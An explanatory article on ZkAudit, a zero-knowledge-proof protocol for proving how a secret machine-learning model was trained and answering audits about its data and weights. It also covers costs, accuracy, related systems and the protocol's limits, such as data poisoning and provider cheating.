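# ZkAudit: auditing AI models with zero-knowledge proofs while data and weights stay secret

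## Why audits collide with trade secrets, and the cryptography ZkAudit uses

ZkAudit is a protocol for auditing machine-learning models whose owners keep both the model and its training data secret. A company that uses it publishes short cryptographic fingerprints of the data and the finished model, and a proof that the model was trained on that data. Later it can answer questions about either one and prove that it computed each answer honestly. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, by Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, introduced the protocol. The five authors worked at Stanford, Berkeley, the University of Chicago and the University of Illinois. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 6 April 2024 and published it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

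"Trustless" in the title means that the person asking the question can believe the answer without trusting the company or anybody else. The provider, which cryptographers call the prover, is the company or person who trains the model and makes the proofs. The auditor, or verifier, is anyone who asks a question and checks the proof. ZkAudit hides the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but reveals its architecture, the layout of the network.

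### The rightsholder's problem

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues start with a rightsholder who wants to know whether a provider trained a model on a copyrighted work. Finding out requires the training data, which the provider treats as a trade secret and in some fields, such as medicine, often could not release anyway. So the rightsholder has to persuade the provider to let an outsider inspect the data and the model, and both have to agree on who it is. This problem is older than AI, and *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) describes other cases of it. Firms show proprietary information to a negotiating partner, who can exploit it if the deal falls through, and regulators have to disclose their algorithmic tools, which risks teaching people how to get around them.

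The most direct audit is to do the training again. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable weights in it. Training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) begins with random weights, or with weights from an earlier model, and a small batch of examples. The computer runs the batch through the network (the forward pass) and measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. It then works backwards through the network to find which way each weight should move to reduce the error (the backward pass), and moves every weight slightly in that direction:

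w′ = w + η · Δw

Here w is the old weight, Δw is the direction of improvement, and η is the learning rate, a small number such as 0.01. Training repeats this update with a new batch each time, for thousands or millions of steps. "Stochastic" refers to the random choice of batches. A computer derives its random choices from a starting number called the seed, so anyone who has the data, the seed and the final weights can replay the run and compare results. This answers the rightsholder's question, but the provider has to reveal the data and weights it wanted to protect.

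Multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result together without showing one another their inputs. The more efficient kinds guarantee a correct result only if all the parties follow the protocol, which is a poor assumption for an audit. The kinds that withstand cheating need a great deal of network traffic. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training an eight-layer network this way could require transferring up to 5 petabytes of data, which would cost $450,000 at a cloud transfer fee of nine cents a gigabyte.

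They base this rough estimate on Pentyala, Dowsley and De Cock (2021), *Privacy-Preserving Video Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, which measured classification, a much smaller task than training. The network had about 1.48 million weights and named the emotion in a video of three to five seconds. With two servers, either of which might cheat, one classification took 8,424 seconds and 7,783 gigabytes of traffic per server. Five petabytes is only about 640 times that, so the estimate looks low for all but the shortest training runs. With four servers, at most one of them corrupt, the traffic fell to 4.6 gigabytes. The prohibitive traffic therefore arises when the provider and auditor run MPC with no other parties. Adding servers greatly reduces it, but the two sides must then agree on who runs them, so the rightsholder again has to find acceptable outsiders.

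That leaves the trusted third party, an outside evaluator who sees the secrets and reports back. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues call such evaluators "rarely practical". The evaluator needs access to the trade secrets, a deep understanding of training, and security good enough to prevent leaks, all of which costs money. The researchers also say that in many cases no evaluator exists whom both sides would accept. They offer no data for this claim, and it is harder to defend as a general rule now that some AI companies admit outside evaluators. It remains plausible for a single photographer or publisher who has a question but no leverage.

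### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

ZkAudit replaces the third party with two cryptographic tools. The simpler one is the commitment, a published value that prevents the owner of hidden data from changing it later. In practice, a provider makes one with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same hash, so a provider that has published the hash of its weights cannot later substitute other weights.

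A commitment must also hide the data it commits to, and a plain hash does this poorly when outsiders can guess that data. If a provider published a plain hash of every training image, anyone with a copy of a photograph could hash it and check the list for a match. The usual remedy is a salt, a secret random value that the provider mixes in before hashing, so that a correct guess no longer produces a matching hash. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues salt the model's weights for this reason.

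The other tool is the ZK-SNARK, or "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". The prover computes a function F(x, w) of a public input x and a private input w, and produces a proof, π, that lets a verifier check the result without seeing w. *Bridging the Gap* (Kang and Gan, 2023) illustrates this with a sudoku. The starting squares are public, the rest of the solution is private, and the prover wants to show that they have solved the puzzle without revealing the solution.

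Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list five properties of ZK-SNARKs, and an audit needs all of them.

- Completeness: a prover who did the computation correctly can always produce a proof that passes.
- Knowledge soundness: a prover with limited computing power cannot produce a passing proof of a computation that went wrong. In the sudoku, nobody can fake a proof without having a solution.
- Zero knowledge: the proof reveals nothing about the private input beyond what the output and the public input already contain.
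- Succinctness: the proof is small even where the computation is large, typically a few kilobytes for a neural network.
- Non-interactivity: after handing over the proof, the prover has nothing more to do. A court or a journalist can check it years later, and the provider need not cooperate or even still exist.

The zero-knowledge property doesn't hide what an audit's answer itself reveals. If an auditor asks for the training data, an honest answer discloses it, however good the cryptography. A provider has to check what each answer would reveal before agreeing to give it.

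The commitment and the proof must be tied together, or a provider could commit to one model and run its proof on another. The proof therefore includes the hashing and shows that the private weights yield the published commitment. This adds a lot of computation. Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) found in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that, for the image classifiers they tested, hashing the weights took about as much computation as running the network.

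### From a neural network to a grid of whole numbers

Before an ordinary program can be used with a ZK-SNARK, someone must rewrite its computation as a grid of whole numbers and a set of rules that the numbers obey if and only if the computation is correct. The numbers belong to a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to q − 1, where q is a large prime. Arithmetic wraps around to 0 on reaching q, so a negative number such as −10 becomes q − 10. Kang and colleagues used a 254-bit prime, which has about 77 decimal digits.

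There are three kinds of rule, or constraint. An equality constraint requires two cells to hold the same value. A lookup constraint requires some cells of a row to match an entry in a fixed table. A polynomial constraint requires a formula of additions and multiplications to equal zero along a row.

A tiny example needs all three. Take two artificial neurons that both receive the inputs 2 and 3. The first has the weights 4 and −1, the second 1 and −4. Each neuron computes a dot product, multiplying every input by its weight and adding up the results, and then applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The grid looks like this:

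| Row | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −4 | −10 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | −10 | 0 | (empty) |

Rows 1 and 2 hold the dot products, with the inputs in A and B, the weights in C and D, and the result in E. The polynomial constraint is E − A·C − B·D = 0. In row 1 that gives 5 − 8 + 3 = 0. If a provider wrote 6 in E instead, the left side would equal 1 rather than 0, and the proof would fail.

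Row 3 holds two ReLU pairs. Equality constraints copy the 5 from the end of row 1 into A and the −10 from the end of row 2 into C. ReLU depends on whether a number is negative, which is awkward to express with additions and multiplications, so the lookup table lists every permitted pair: (−10, 0), (−9, 0) and so on up to (5, 5) and beyond. The table contains (5, 5) and (−10, 0), but not a forged pair such as (−10, 3).

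The dot-product formula doesn't apply to row 3 and would fail there, so real grids have an extra column of zeros and ones that switches each formula on or off row by row. The number of rows must also be a power of two, so this grid would need a blank fourth row. Proving takes more computation when the grid has more rows, columns, or lookup tables, or when the formulas have a higher degree. According to Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the choice of layout and proving software can change the proving time by a factor of a thousand or more.

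ZkAudit then turns the filled grid into a proof using halo2, a general-purpose library from the developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash. Halo2 fits a polynomial through the values in each column, the provider commits to these polynomials, and the constraints become equations between them. Two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points, so an equation that fails anywhere in the grid will almost certainly fail at a random point from such a large field. The auditor can therefore check a few values instead of the whole grid. The random point comes from hashing the provider's commitments, so the auditor does not have to send one.

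The version of halo2 that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues prefer is not completely trustless. It relies on a public string of numbers built from a secret random value, and anyone who knew that value could forge proofs. More than 75 participants generated the string jointly, and it is safe as long as at least one of them was honest. An alternative version needs no such string but produces larger proofs.

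Division in a finite field doesn't approximate ordinary division. In a field with q = 101, dividing 7 by 2 gives 54 rather than 3.5, because 2 × 54 = 108, which wraps around to 7. The provider therefore supplies the quotient and remainder as extra cells. The polynomial constraint checks that 7 = 3 × 2 + 1, and lookup tables check that the remainder is at least zero and smaller than the divisor.

Decimals are the other obstacle. Neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, whose decimal point shifts with the size of the number, and imitating these in a finite field takes an enormous amount of computation. ZkAudit instead uses fixed-point arithmetic, which multiplies each real number by a fixed scale factor and rounds the result to a whole number. With a scale factor of 1,000, 0.5 becomes 500. In a worked example by Kang and Gan, a network that reads handwritten digits gives the correct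 digit, a 5, a score of 6614. Dividing by the scale factor of 512 gives the real score, about 12.918.

Addition works as usual in this format, but multiplication requires an extra step. The product of 500 and 250 is 125,000, which includes the scale factor twice, so the provider has to divide by 1,000 to get 125. Each rescaling reintroduces the awkward division and loses a little precision to rounding. A larger scale factor reduces the rounding error, but it requires larger lookup tables, which slow down the proofs.

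### The work behind the proposal

The idea of auditing secret software with these tools goes back at least to *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll's 2015 doctoral thesis at Princeton. Kroll considered decisions such as whom to select for a tax audit or an airport search. He argued that publishing the source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that such a decision was fair, and that it can help tax cheats game the system. He proposed instead that the authority commit to its decision rule and then prove in zero knowledge that it had followed the rule.

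Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023), in *Confidential-PROFITT*, applied zero-knowledge proofs to the training of decision trees, models that reach a decision through a series of simple tests on the data. An audit of a finished model depends heavily on which test cases the auditor picks, so they designed training algorithms that enforce fairness and had the company prove that it had used one of them. On four standard datasets, including one on credit defaults, a company could certify its tree to an auditor in under two minutes. Neither this method nor Kroll's extended to deep neural networks, which require far more computation than decision trees.

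In 2022, Kang and colleagues, who include four of ZkAudit's five authors, applied zero-knowledge proofs to neural networks, though only for inference, the running of a finished model. Earlier proofs had covered toy datasets of tiny images. Kang's group proved the output of MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, on full-size photographs from the benchmark ImageNet. The largest version they tested had the right label among its top five guesses 79% of the time. A proof for one image took about 41 minutes to make and 10 seconds to check, and was 5,952 bytes long. They also designed a way for a customer to verify a hidden model's accuracy before paying for it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a review of cryptographic schemes for certifying models, concludes that this procedure "gets the core design right" and resists the data-forging attacks the review develops.

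In April 2023 Kang released the software as an open-source library, zkml, which by then could produce a proof for an ImageNet model with 92.4% accuracy in under 45 minutes. The announcement already outlined ZkAudit, in which a provider would commit to a model, prove that it had trained the model on a hidden dataset, and then answer audit questions about that dataset.

Two weeks later Kang and three co-authors proposed a use for zkml in *Empowering Users to Verify Twitter's Algorithmic Integrity with zkml*. Twitter had just published the code that selects and ranks posts for its "For You" page, but it withheld the ranking model's weights to protect users' privacy, so outsiders could not tell what the company was running. Under the proposal, Twitter would commit to one version of the model and prove that this version had produced a given tweet's score for a given user. Checking such a proof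 took 8.4 milliseconds on a laptop. A user who suspected that Twitter was suppressing a tweet could request proofs for that tweet and the others on their timeline, and compare the scores. The four authors demonstrated the method on a model they had converted themselves. The method covered only ranking. They left the other stages, such as the choice of candidate tweets, to other cryptographic tools.

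Even with Twitter's full cooperation, such a proof would show only that the company had used the model it committed to. It would not show how Twitter had trained that model or on what data, which is what the rightsholder wants to know. Proofs of training existed before ZkAudit, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues found them too limited for this purpose. Some handled only small models such as logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Others covered neural networks but left out the softmax, the function that turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities.

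## How a provider proves that it trained the committed model

ZkAudit-T, the first half of the protocol, proves that a provider trained its committed weights on its committed data. Training can start from random weights or from a public pre-trained model. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues describe ZkAudit-T in four steps.

1. The provider commits to every training example separately, for instance an image together with its label. It sorts the commitments as if alphabetically and posts the list.
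2. A public source of random bits determines the order in which training goes through the examples.
3. The provider trains the model in that order and proves each batch: the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update.
4. The provider publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

The proofs must form a chain in which each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Otherwise, the provider could swap in a different model partway through training. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues allow for up to four hashes, commitments and proofs per step, which is enough to commit to the weights each time.

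Many providers fine-tune an already trained model, adapting only some of its layers to a new task. The other layers are "frozen", meaning their weights don't change, so the proof only has to cover their forward pass. Proving fine-tuning therefore takes less computation than proving training from scratch.

### Why the provider must not choose the order

SGD produces different weights when the same examples arrive in a different order, so a provider that picks the order can influence the model even if nothing is wrong with the data and every update is correct. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) on undetectable backdoors, which make a model behave differently on particular inputs. To keep the provider from choosing the order, it must first commit to its data and to using random bits that the public source will release later. Sorting the list also stops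 the provider from arranging the examples to suit itself.

The provider can also generate the random bits without a public source. It hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. The root serves as the random bits, and hashing it again produces more.

In this version, a provider that dislikes the resulting order can choose new salts for its commitments, compute a new root and train again before publishing anything. It only has to make proofs for the run it likes best. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness for proofs of training in general.

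Tan and colleagues measured how much a provider could gain by retrying. They trained a reference model that sorts cases into two classes, then trained 1,000 more models with different seeds, all of which would have come with valid proofs. A provider could choose among the seeds to push up to 13.4% of the confident predictions towards the opposite class. The threshold for "confident" was low, since it included any prediction with a probability outside the range from 0.45 to 0.55.

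Their remedy is to prove something about the finished model instead of the training run. Some training problems have a single best solution, and for these they use the following bound:

distance from the best weights ≤ size of the gradient ÷ regularization strength

The gradient is the slope of the error at the committed weights, and regularization is a penalty on large weights. The provider proves that the gradient is small, so the random choices made during training no longer matter. Tan and colleagues tested this on two simple classifiers, logistic regression and support vector machines. A deep network trained in the usual way has no single best solution, so ZkAudit's safer option is to use a public source of randomness, which both sides then have to trust. A provider that starts from random weights should draw them from this source too, because otherwise it could keep redrawing them.

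### Arithmetic precise enough for training

Kang's group proved the forward pass of image classifiers in 2022. The backward pass needs few new operations. For example, the backward pass of a convolution, which slides a small filter across an image, is itself a convolution with different inputs. The main difficulty is precision, because the 2022 proofs used 8-bit numbers and rounded every division down.

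Suppose the scale factor is 1,000, the gradient is 0.08, and the learning rate is 0.01. The grid stores the gradient and learning rate as 80 and 10. Their product is 800, and dividing by the scale factor gives 0.8. Rounding down gives 0, so the weight never changes, however often the step is repeated. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives 1, which stands for 0.001 and is close to the correct 0.0008. A gradient of 0.03 would produce an update of 0 with either method, so training also needs a larger scale factor. At 32,768, the largest that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested, the update for the 0.08 gradient is 26, which stands for about 0.00079.

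To round the quotient b = a/c to the nearest whole number, ZkAudit uses this constraint:

2a + c = 2c · b + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c

With a = 7 and c = 4, the left side is 18. Since 18 = 8 × 2 + 2, the answer is b = 2, whereas rounding 1.75 down would give 1. The remainder r must be strictly less than 2c. If r could equal 2c, a provider dividing 6 by 4 could choose between b = 2 with r = 0 and b = 1 with r = 8, because both satisfy the equation. The range check for rounded division needs a lookup table of 2²ᴺ entries, while ordinary division needs only 2ᴺ.

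Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compared the two kinds of division on three versions of MobileNet from the 2022 work, measuring how often the right label was among the top five guesses on ImageNet. Rounding instead of rounding down raised the score from 59.1% to 70.4% for the smallest version and from 79.2% to 88.8% for the most accurate one. The researchers inferred that rounding down would also harm fine-tuning, which is likely given how small the updates are, but they tested only finished models and did not measure that loss directly.

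The softmax posed a separate problem. For raw scores x and probabilities y, its formula is:

yᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Take two scores whose exponentials are 0.5 and 1. They add up to 1.5, so the probabilities should be 1/3 and 2/3. With a scale factor of 1,000, the grid stores the exponentials as 500 and 1,000 and their sum as 1,500. There are three ways to do the division:

| Method | Calculation | Stored result | Real value |
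|---|---|---|---|
| Divide directly | 500/1,500 and 1,000/1,500 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.001 |
| Rescale the sum first | 500/2 and 1,000/2 | 250 and 500 | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| Scale up the exponentials first | 500,000/1,500 and 1,000,000/1,500 | 333 and 667 | 0.333 and 0.667 |

ZkAudit uses the third method. Direct division cancels the scale factor and loses nearly all the precision. Rescaling the sum turns 1.5 into 2, which makes both probabilities a quarter too low. This error would matter a great deal in training, because for the usual classification loss the backward pass starts from the probabilities minus the right answer. If the second class is correct, the starting values should be 0.333 and −0.333. The second method would give 0.25 and −0.5, and the error would spread to every layer being trained.

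Exponentials also grow very quickly, so a score of 20 gives about 485 million. ZkAudit therefore subtracts the largest score from all the scores, which leaves the probabilities unchanged and keeps every exponential between 0 and 1. The provider must prove that it found the largest score. For two numbers a and b with claimed maximum c, the constraint (c − a)(c − b) = 0 forces c to equal one of them, and a lookup table confirms that neither c − a nor c − b is negative. Repeating this along the list gives the overall maximum. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues removed their softmax method, training failed because the numbers left the range that the proof could handle.

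### What the proofs guarantee

The security argument has two parts, the first of which is knowledge soundness. To break it, a provider would have to forge at least one proof or find two inputs with the same hash. Each is practically impossible, but a long training run gives the provider many chances.

Cryptographers measure this in bits. With λ bits of security, an attacker's chance of success is about 1 in 2 to the power λ. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues count at most D + 4T hashes, commitments and proofs for D examples and T training steps. The chance of breaking at least one is no greater than the sum of the individual chances, a rule known as the union bound. The protocol therefore keeps at least this many bits:

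λ − log₂(D + 4T)

For five million items the loss is about 22 bits, which reduces 128 bits of security to 106. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues write the result as λ/(D + 4T) instead, which would leave almost no security. This appears to be a slip, because they also estimate a loss of about 25 bits when T is in the millions. They aim for 100 bits overall, and halo2's 128 bits are enough for that.

ZkAudit is also zero-knowledge, a property it gets from halo2 and the salted commitments. The auditor can still tell how many examples the provider used from the number of commitments, and how long the training run was from the public training procedure.

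The auditor also learns the architecture. In the preprint's abstract, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that providers can hide their weights "but not architecture". In the ICML abstract, they omit this qualification and say that providers can keep their "models and data secret". The preprint's wording describes the protocol accurately, because an auditor checks a proof against the rules of the grid, and those rules depend on the types and sizes of the network's layers. In the preprint, they list the lack of privacy for the architecture as one of two major limitations. The other is data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data. Alluri (2024) also notes in the lecture slides *AI Auditing with ZK* that the architecture is not private.

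If the provider uses the version of halo2 that relies on a jointly generated public string, it can reuse that string for every later audit, because the string isn't tied to a particular computation.

### Accuracy and cost

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues timed the proof of one training step on a single example. They used MobileNet v2 with images of 224 by 224 pixels, and a small recommender system that predicts film ratings.

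| Scale factor | MobileNet v2 | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | not reported | 3.16 s |
| 4,096 | 47.5 s | 5.54 s |
| 8,192 | 87.8 s | 10.49 s |
| 16,384 | 167.0 s | 23.79 s |
| 32,768 | 328.3 s | not reported |

Doubling the scale factor roughly doubles the proving time, because the lookup tables double in size. Checking a proof is much faster, at about 10 milliseconds for MobileNet and 6 for the recommender, and the time hardly depends on the scale factor. The proofs are about 9 kilobytes long for MobileNet and 4.6 for the recommender.

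ZkAudit's experiments ran on a cloud machine rented at $1.286 an hour, so the slowest MobileNet proof costs about 12 cents per image. The largest image dataset in the experiments has 15,557 training images, and a single pass through it would cost about $1,800 and take one machine 59 days. Several machines could share the work, since the provider knows the weights at every step once training is over.

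For accuracy, they fine-tuned MobileNet on three image datasets and compared the results with ordinary floating-point training.

| Dataset | Task | Training images | ZkAudit-T | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dermnet | 23 skin diseases | 15,557 | 38.5% | 39.0% |
| flowers-102 | 102 kinds of flower | 1,020 | 79.7% | 80.4% |
| cars | 196 kinds of car | 8,144 | 49.8% | 50.4% |

The loss is at most 0.7 points. The proofs account for little of the low scores on skin diseases and cars, since ordinary training did barely better. The recommender, trained on about 900,000 film ratings, matched ordinary training at a scale factor of 8,192.

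Waiwitlikhit and colleagues measured the accuracies by carrying out the full training in fixed-point arithmetic. They estimated the cost of proving a complete run from the proving times, without generating the proofs for one. The lowest estimate for a model within 1% of ordinary accuracy is $282. At 12 cents an image, this would pay for about 2,400 images, little more than two passes through the flower dataset. The cheapest result must therefore come from a very short run, a smaller version of MobileNet or a lower scale factor.

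ZkAudit doesn't report which layers were trained, so its proving times are hard to apply elsewhere. If only the last layers changed, the proofs left out most of the backward pass, and proving the training of the whole network would take longer.

Even so, the estimates compare well with the alternatives that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues considered. Proving just the multiplications and additions for one image with the fastest earlier system would take an estimated 31,011 seconds, about 95 times as long as ZkAudit's slowest proof. For a small image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, ZkAudit-T would cost $2,417. Training the same classifier with a multi-party computation scheme by Rathee and colleagues would cost $475,234 for the network traffic alone, and that scheme assumes that the participants follow the protocol. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expect to cut ZkAudit's costs by a factor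 of ten or more with folding, a technique that merges the proofs of repeated computations, but they have not implemented it.

### Other proofs of training from the same period

In 2023, Garg, Goel and colleagues formally defined such proofs in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* and built one for logistic regression. Their 4-gigabyte dataset had 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Training took about one second, while making the proof took about 70 minutes, not counting an untimed preparatory phase. Checking the proof took under half a minute. The proof was up to 350 megabytes because they accepted a larger proof in return for a faster prover.

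Garg and colleagues saw a use for such a simple model on top of a large one. A provider could commit to a pre-trained network's outputs and prove that it had honestly trained a small classifier on them. This resembles fine-tuning in ZkAudit with all but the last layer frozen, except that ZkAudit's proof also covers the forward pass through the frozen layers.

Also in 2023, *zkDL*, by Sun, Bai and colleagues, proved training steps for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights. Proving one update on a batch of 64 images took less than a second on a data-center graphics processor. *zkDL* groups the proofs of many layers and training steps so that the processor can handle them in parallel. Without grouping, an update took 45 to 49 seconds. Per image, the grouped version is thousands of times faster than ZkAudit, but the two networks are very different. *zkDL* used plain fully connected layers,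 which use each weight once per image, while the convolutions in ZkAudit's MobileNet apply the same weights at many positions.

Sun has since stopped working on the project. On the project page, *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, Sun gives a slower figure of one minute per update and explains that a few people could not handle the remaining work, which included adapting models to fixed-point arithmetic and rebuilding standard machine-learning software for finite fields. Sun also considered the remaining cryptographic overhead a fundamental obstacle that would take "revolutionary advancements in cryptography" to overcome.

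*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented a system called Kaizen two months before ZkAudit. Kaizen has an important advantage for long training runs, because each new proof also confirms the previous one and the auditor only has to check the last. For VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, that proof was 1.36 megabytes and took 103 milliseconds to check, however many steps the training had. ZkAudit's proofs accumulate, so a million separate MobileNet proofs would fill about 9 gigabytes and take almost three hours to check. Kaizen needed 22 minutes to prove one update on 16 images, or about 82 seconds per image, which is within ZkAudit's range. Alluri lists a later figure of just under 15 minutes.

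Waiwitlikhit and colleagues nevertheless describe ZkAudit as the first fully private training scheme for realistic datasets that withstands cheating participants. Their reason is that it can prove the softmax, which they say *zkDL* and Kaizen avoided by training their classifiers with a simpler measure of error, the squared difference between the output and the right answer. Alluri likewise lists ZkAudit as the only one of the systems compared that can prove the softmax in training. This supports a fairly narrow claim to being first. Most providers use the softmax and would have to change how they train their models if a proof system did not support it. But Waiwitlikhit and colleagues go too far when they write that no existing work could compute the backward pass, since both *zkDL* and Kaizen did so.

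## What the audits showed and what a valid proof leaves open

Once a provider has published its commitments and its proof of training, it can answer questions through ZkAudit-I, the second half of the protocol. The auditor writes the question as an audit function F(data, weights), which takes the training data and the model's weights and returns the answer. For example, a rightsholder's function might compare one photograph with every training image and count the close matches. The provider runs F privately, then publishes the output and a ZK-SNARK showing that it ran F correctly.

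A provider that had trained on a copied photograph might try to run F on a different model or dataset. The provider must therefore hash its weights inside the proof, and the auditor checks that the hash matches the commitment from ZkAudit-T. An audit of the whole training set must also cover every published data commitment, or the provider could leave out incriminating examples.

The audit function F can in principle be any computation, though Waiwitlikhit and colleagues accept that a provider may decline one that outputs the training data. Narrower audits can also reveal too much. If a hospital trained a model on photographs of its patients' skin, searching the training data for someone's photograph would disclose whether that person was a patient.

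A provider can also decline a harmless question because the answer would embarrass it, and the auditor can't tell the two kinds of refusal apart. In Kang and colleagues' 2022 procedure for checking a model's accuracy, the customer and the provider both deposited money, and the provider lost its deposit if it failed or refused to prove the accuracy it had claimed. ZkAudit has no such penalty, so a contract or a regulator would have to impose one.

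### Four audits and their prices

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried four audits as proofs of concept, using the flower images and the film recommender they had trained on the public MovieLens dataset.

| Audit | Question | Dataset | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship | How high does the model rank this item? | MovieLens | $0.42 or $10.59 |
| Counterfactual | What would the model recommend if its training had been different? | MovieLens | $8,456 |
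| Copyright | Does any training image resemble this one? | flowers-102 | $108 |
| Demographic disparity | Which groups appear in the training data, and how often? | flowers-102 | $108 |

The censorship audit is for a user who suspects that a platform is burying an item. It scores the item and a random sample of others, and counts how many of the others rank lower. That share is an estimate of the item's quantile, its position in the full ranking. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. With n independent samples, the probability that the estimate is off by ε or more is at most:

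2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting this equal to a tolerable failure probability δ and solving for n gives the number of samples:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used 600 samples for a margin of 5 percentage points and 14,979 for a margin of 1 point. Both sample sizes correspond to δ = 0.1, or 90% confidence. Dividing the natural logarithm of 20, about 2.996, by 2 × 0.05² gives 599.1, and dividing it by 2 × 0.01² gives 14,978.7, which round up to the two sample sizes. The more usual 95% confidence would take 738 and 18,445 samples, and at the same price per sample the audits would cost about $0.52 and $13. The actual errors were only 1.1 points and 0.1 points, because Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst case and so usually overestimates the error.

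The required sample doesn't grow with the catalogue, so a platform with a hundred million posts would need no more samples than a small one. The larger sample is wasteful for MovieLens, which has only 3,706 films, because scoring all of them for one user would give an exact rank for about $2.60.

The provider must not choose the sample, because it could pick low-scoring films to make the suspect item look highly ranked. A public source of randomness would prevent this, as it does for the training order. If the model ranks an item highly but users never see it, the platform is probably suppressing it at another stage. A low rank is harder to interpret, since the model may have learned that few people like the item, or the provider may have trained it to rank the item low.

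The counterfactual audit can help explain such a result. The provider trains the model twice, the second time with different inputs or settings, proves both runs, and estimates how much the recommendations change. Nearly all of the $8,456 pays for the two proofs of training. The full amount would rent one machine for about nine months at the price in the experiments.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues calculate that their audit would cost 0.07% as much as the average financial audit of an S&P 500 company, which costs $13 million. The comparison is too favourable. The $13 million covers the work of examining a large company's accounts and checking them against outside evidence such as bank records. The $8,456 is an estimate of computing costs for a model with about a million weights, and it leaves out the work of formulating the question, programming the audit function and checking where the data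 came from. The recommender was also trained on only 900,000 ratings. At the same price per rating, an audit covering a billion ratings would cost $9.4 million, and more for a larger model. The estimate does show that the proofs themselves are affordable for a small recommender.

For the copyright audit, the provider runs every training image through a feature extractor, a network that reduces an image to a list of numbers describing its content. It then proves that none of these lists is too similar to the one for the rightsholder's image. Unlike a comparison of hashes, this can catch a cropped or recompressed copy. But the two sides have to agree on an extractor and a similarity threshold. With too strict a threshold, the audit misses altered copies, and with too loose a one, it flags unrelated photographs of the same flower. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues report what the audit cost but not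 how often it made either mistake, so its reliability is unknown.

The price is about 10 cents per image, or roughly $106,000 for a million images. This excludes the proof of training, which the rightsholder also needs because nothing else connects the committed images to the model.

In the demographic audit, the provider assigns each training example to a demographic group and proves summary statistics. This costs the same as the copyright audit because the computation is nearly the same. The experiment used images of flowers, which have no demographic groups, so it could only measure the cost. An audit of photographs of people would need a classifier to assign the groups, and its mistakes would distort the statistics.

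### Before and after the commitment

ZkAudit-T proves that the committed weights came from the committed data, regardless of what that data contains, so it doesn't protect against data poisoning. If an outsider plants doctored images on a website the provider collects data from, the provider can train on them and still produce a valid proof.

The provider may also be the one manipulating the data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, by Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, explains why the usual defences against poisoning then fail. These defences are designed for a provider who wants a good model and an attacker who controls only part of the data. In an audit, a dishonest provider controls all of the data, hides it from the auditor, and can ignore any instruction to filter it.

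A commitment also doesn't show that the data is genuine. In an appendix about Twitter, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues write that the auditor must also be convinced that the input data is valid and that the company converted it correctly into the model's input format. They suggest proving the first with vSQL, a system for proving the results of database queries, and the second with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs. They didn't build this combination, and a proof about a database query would show only that the answer matched the database, which the company could have altered beforehand.

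*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), a paper about proving how well a model will perform on new data, also sets this problem aside. It assumes that somebody has authenticated the committed dataset and explicitly excludes attacks in which the provider forges it.

A provider might instead leave incriminating examples out of the commitment. If training began from publicly generated random weights, this gains it nothing, because it has to leave the same examples out of the training or the proof will fail. There are three ways around this:

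- ZkAudit allows training to start from a public pre-trained model, and the commitment doesn't cover the data behind that model. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues fine-tuned MobileNet in this way on the skin, flower and car images, so a copyright audit of those models would miss a photograph from the original training.
- A provider that supplies its own "random" starting weights could use weights that it had already trained on undisclosed data.
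- A provider could train a second model on the copied works and use its outputs as labels for the committed examples.

Closing the first route requires a proof of the original training too. Using public randomness for the starting weights closes the second, and closing the third requires evidence of where the labels came from.

ZkAudit's proofs apply only to the committed model, so the provider could put a different one into service after the audit. Luck and colleagues describe the standard remedy, in which the auditor signs the commitment to the model that passed, and each customer receives a proof of inference showing that the answer came from that model. This is expensive for large models, but customers could instead wait until the provider has given its answers, then request proofs of a random sample. If one answer in ten differs from what the committed model would have produced, 50 random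 checks will miss the substitution only about 0.5% of the time.

Secure hardware is an alternative to zero-knowledge proofs, but everyone has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) run the audit inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can produce signed evidence of which program it is running. Users can then verify that they are using the audited model. The prototype ran typical benchmarks on Meta's language model Llama-3.1.

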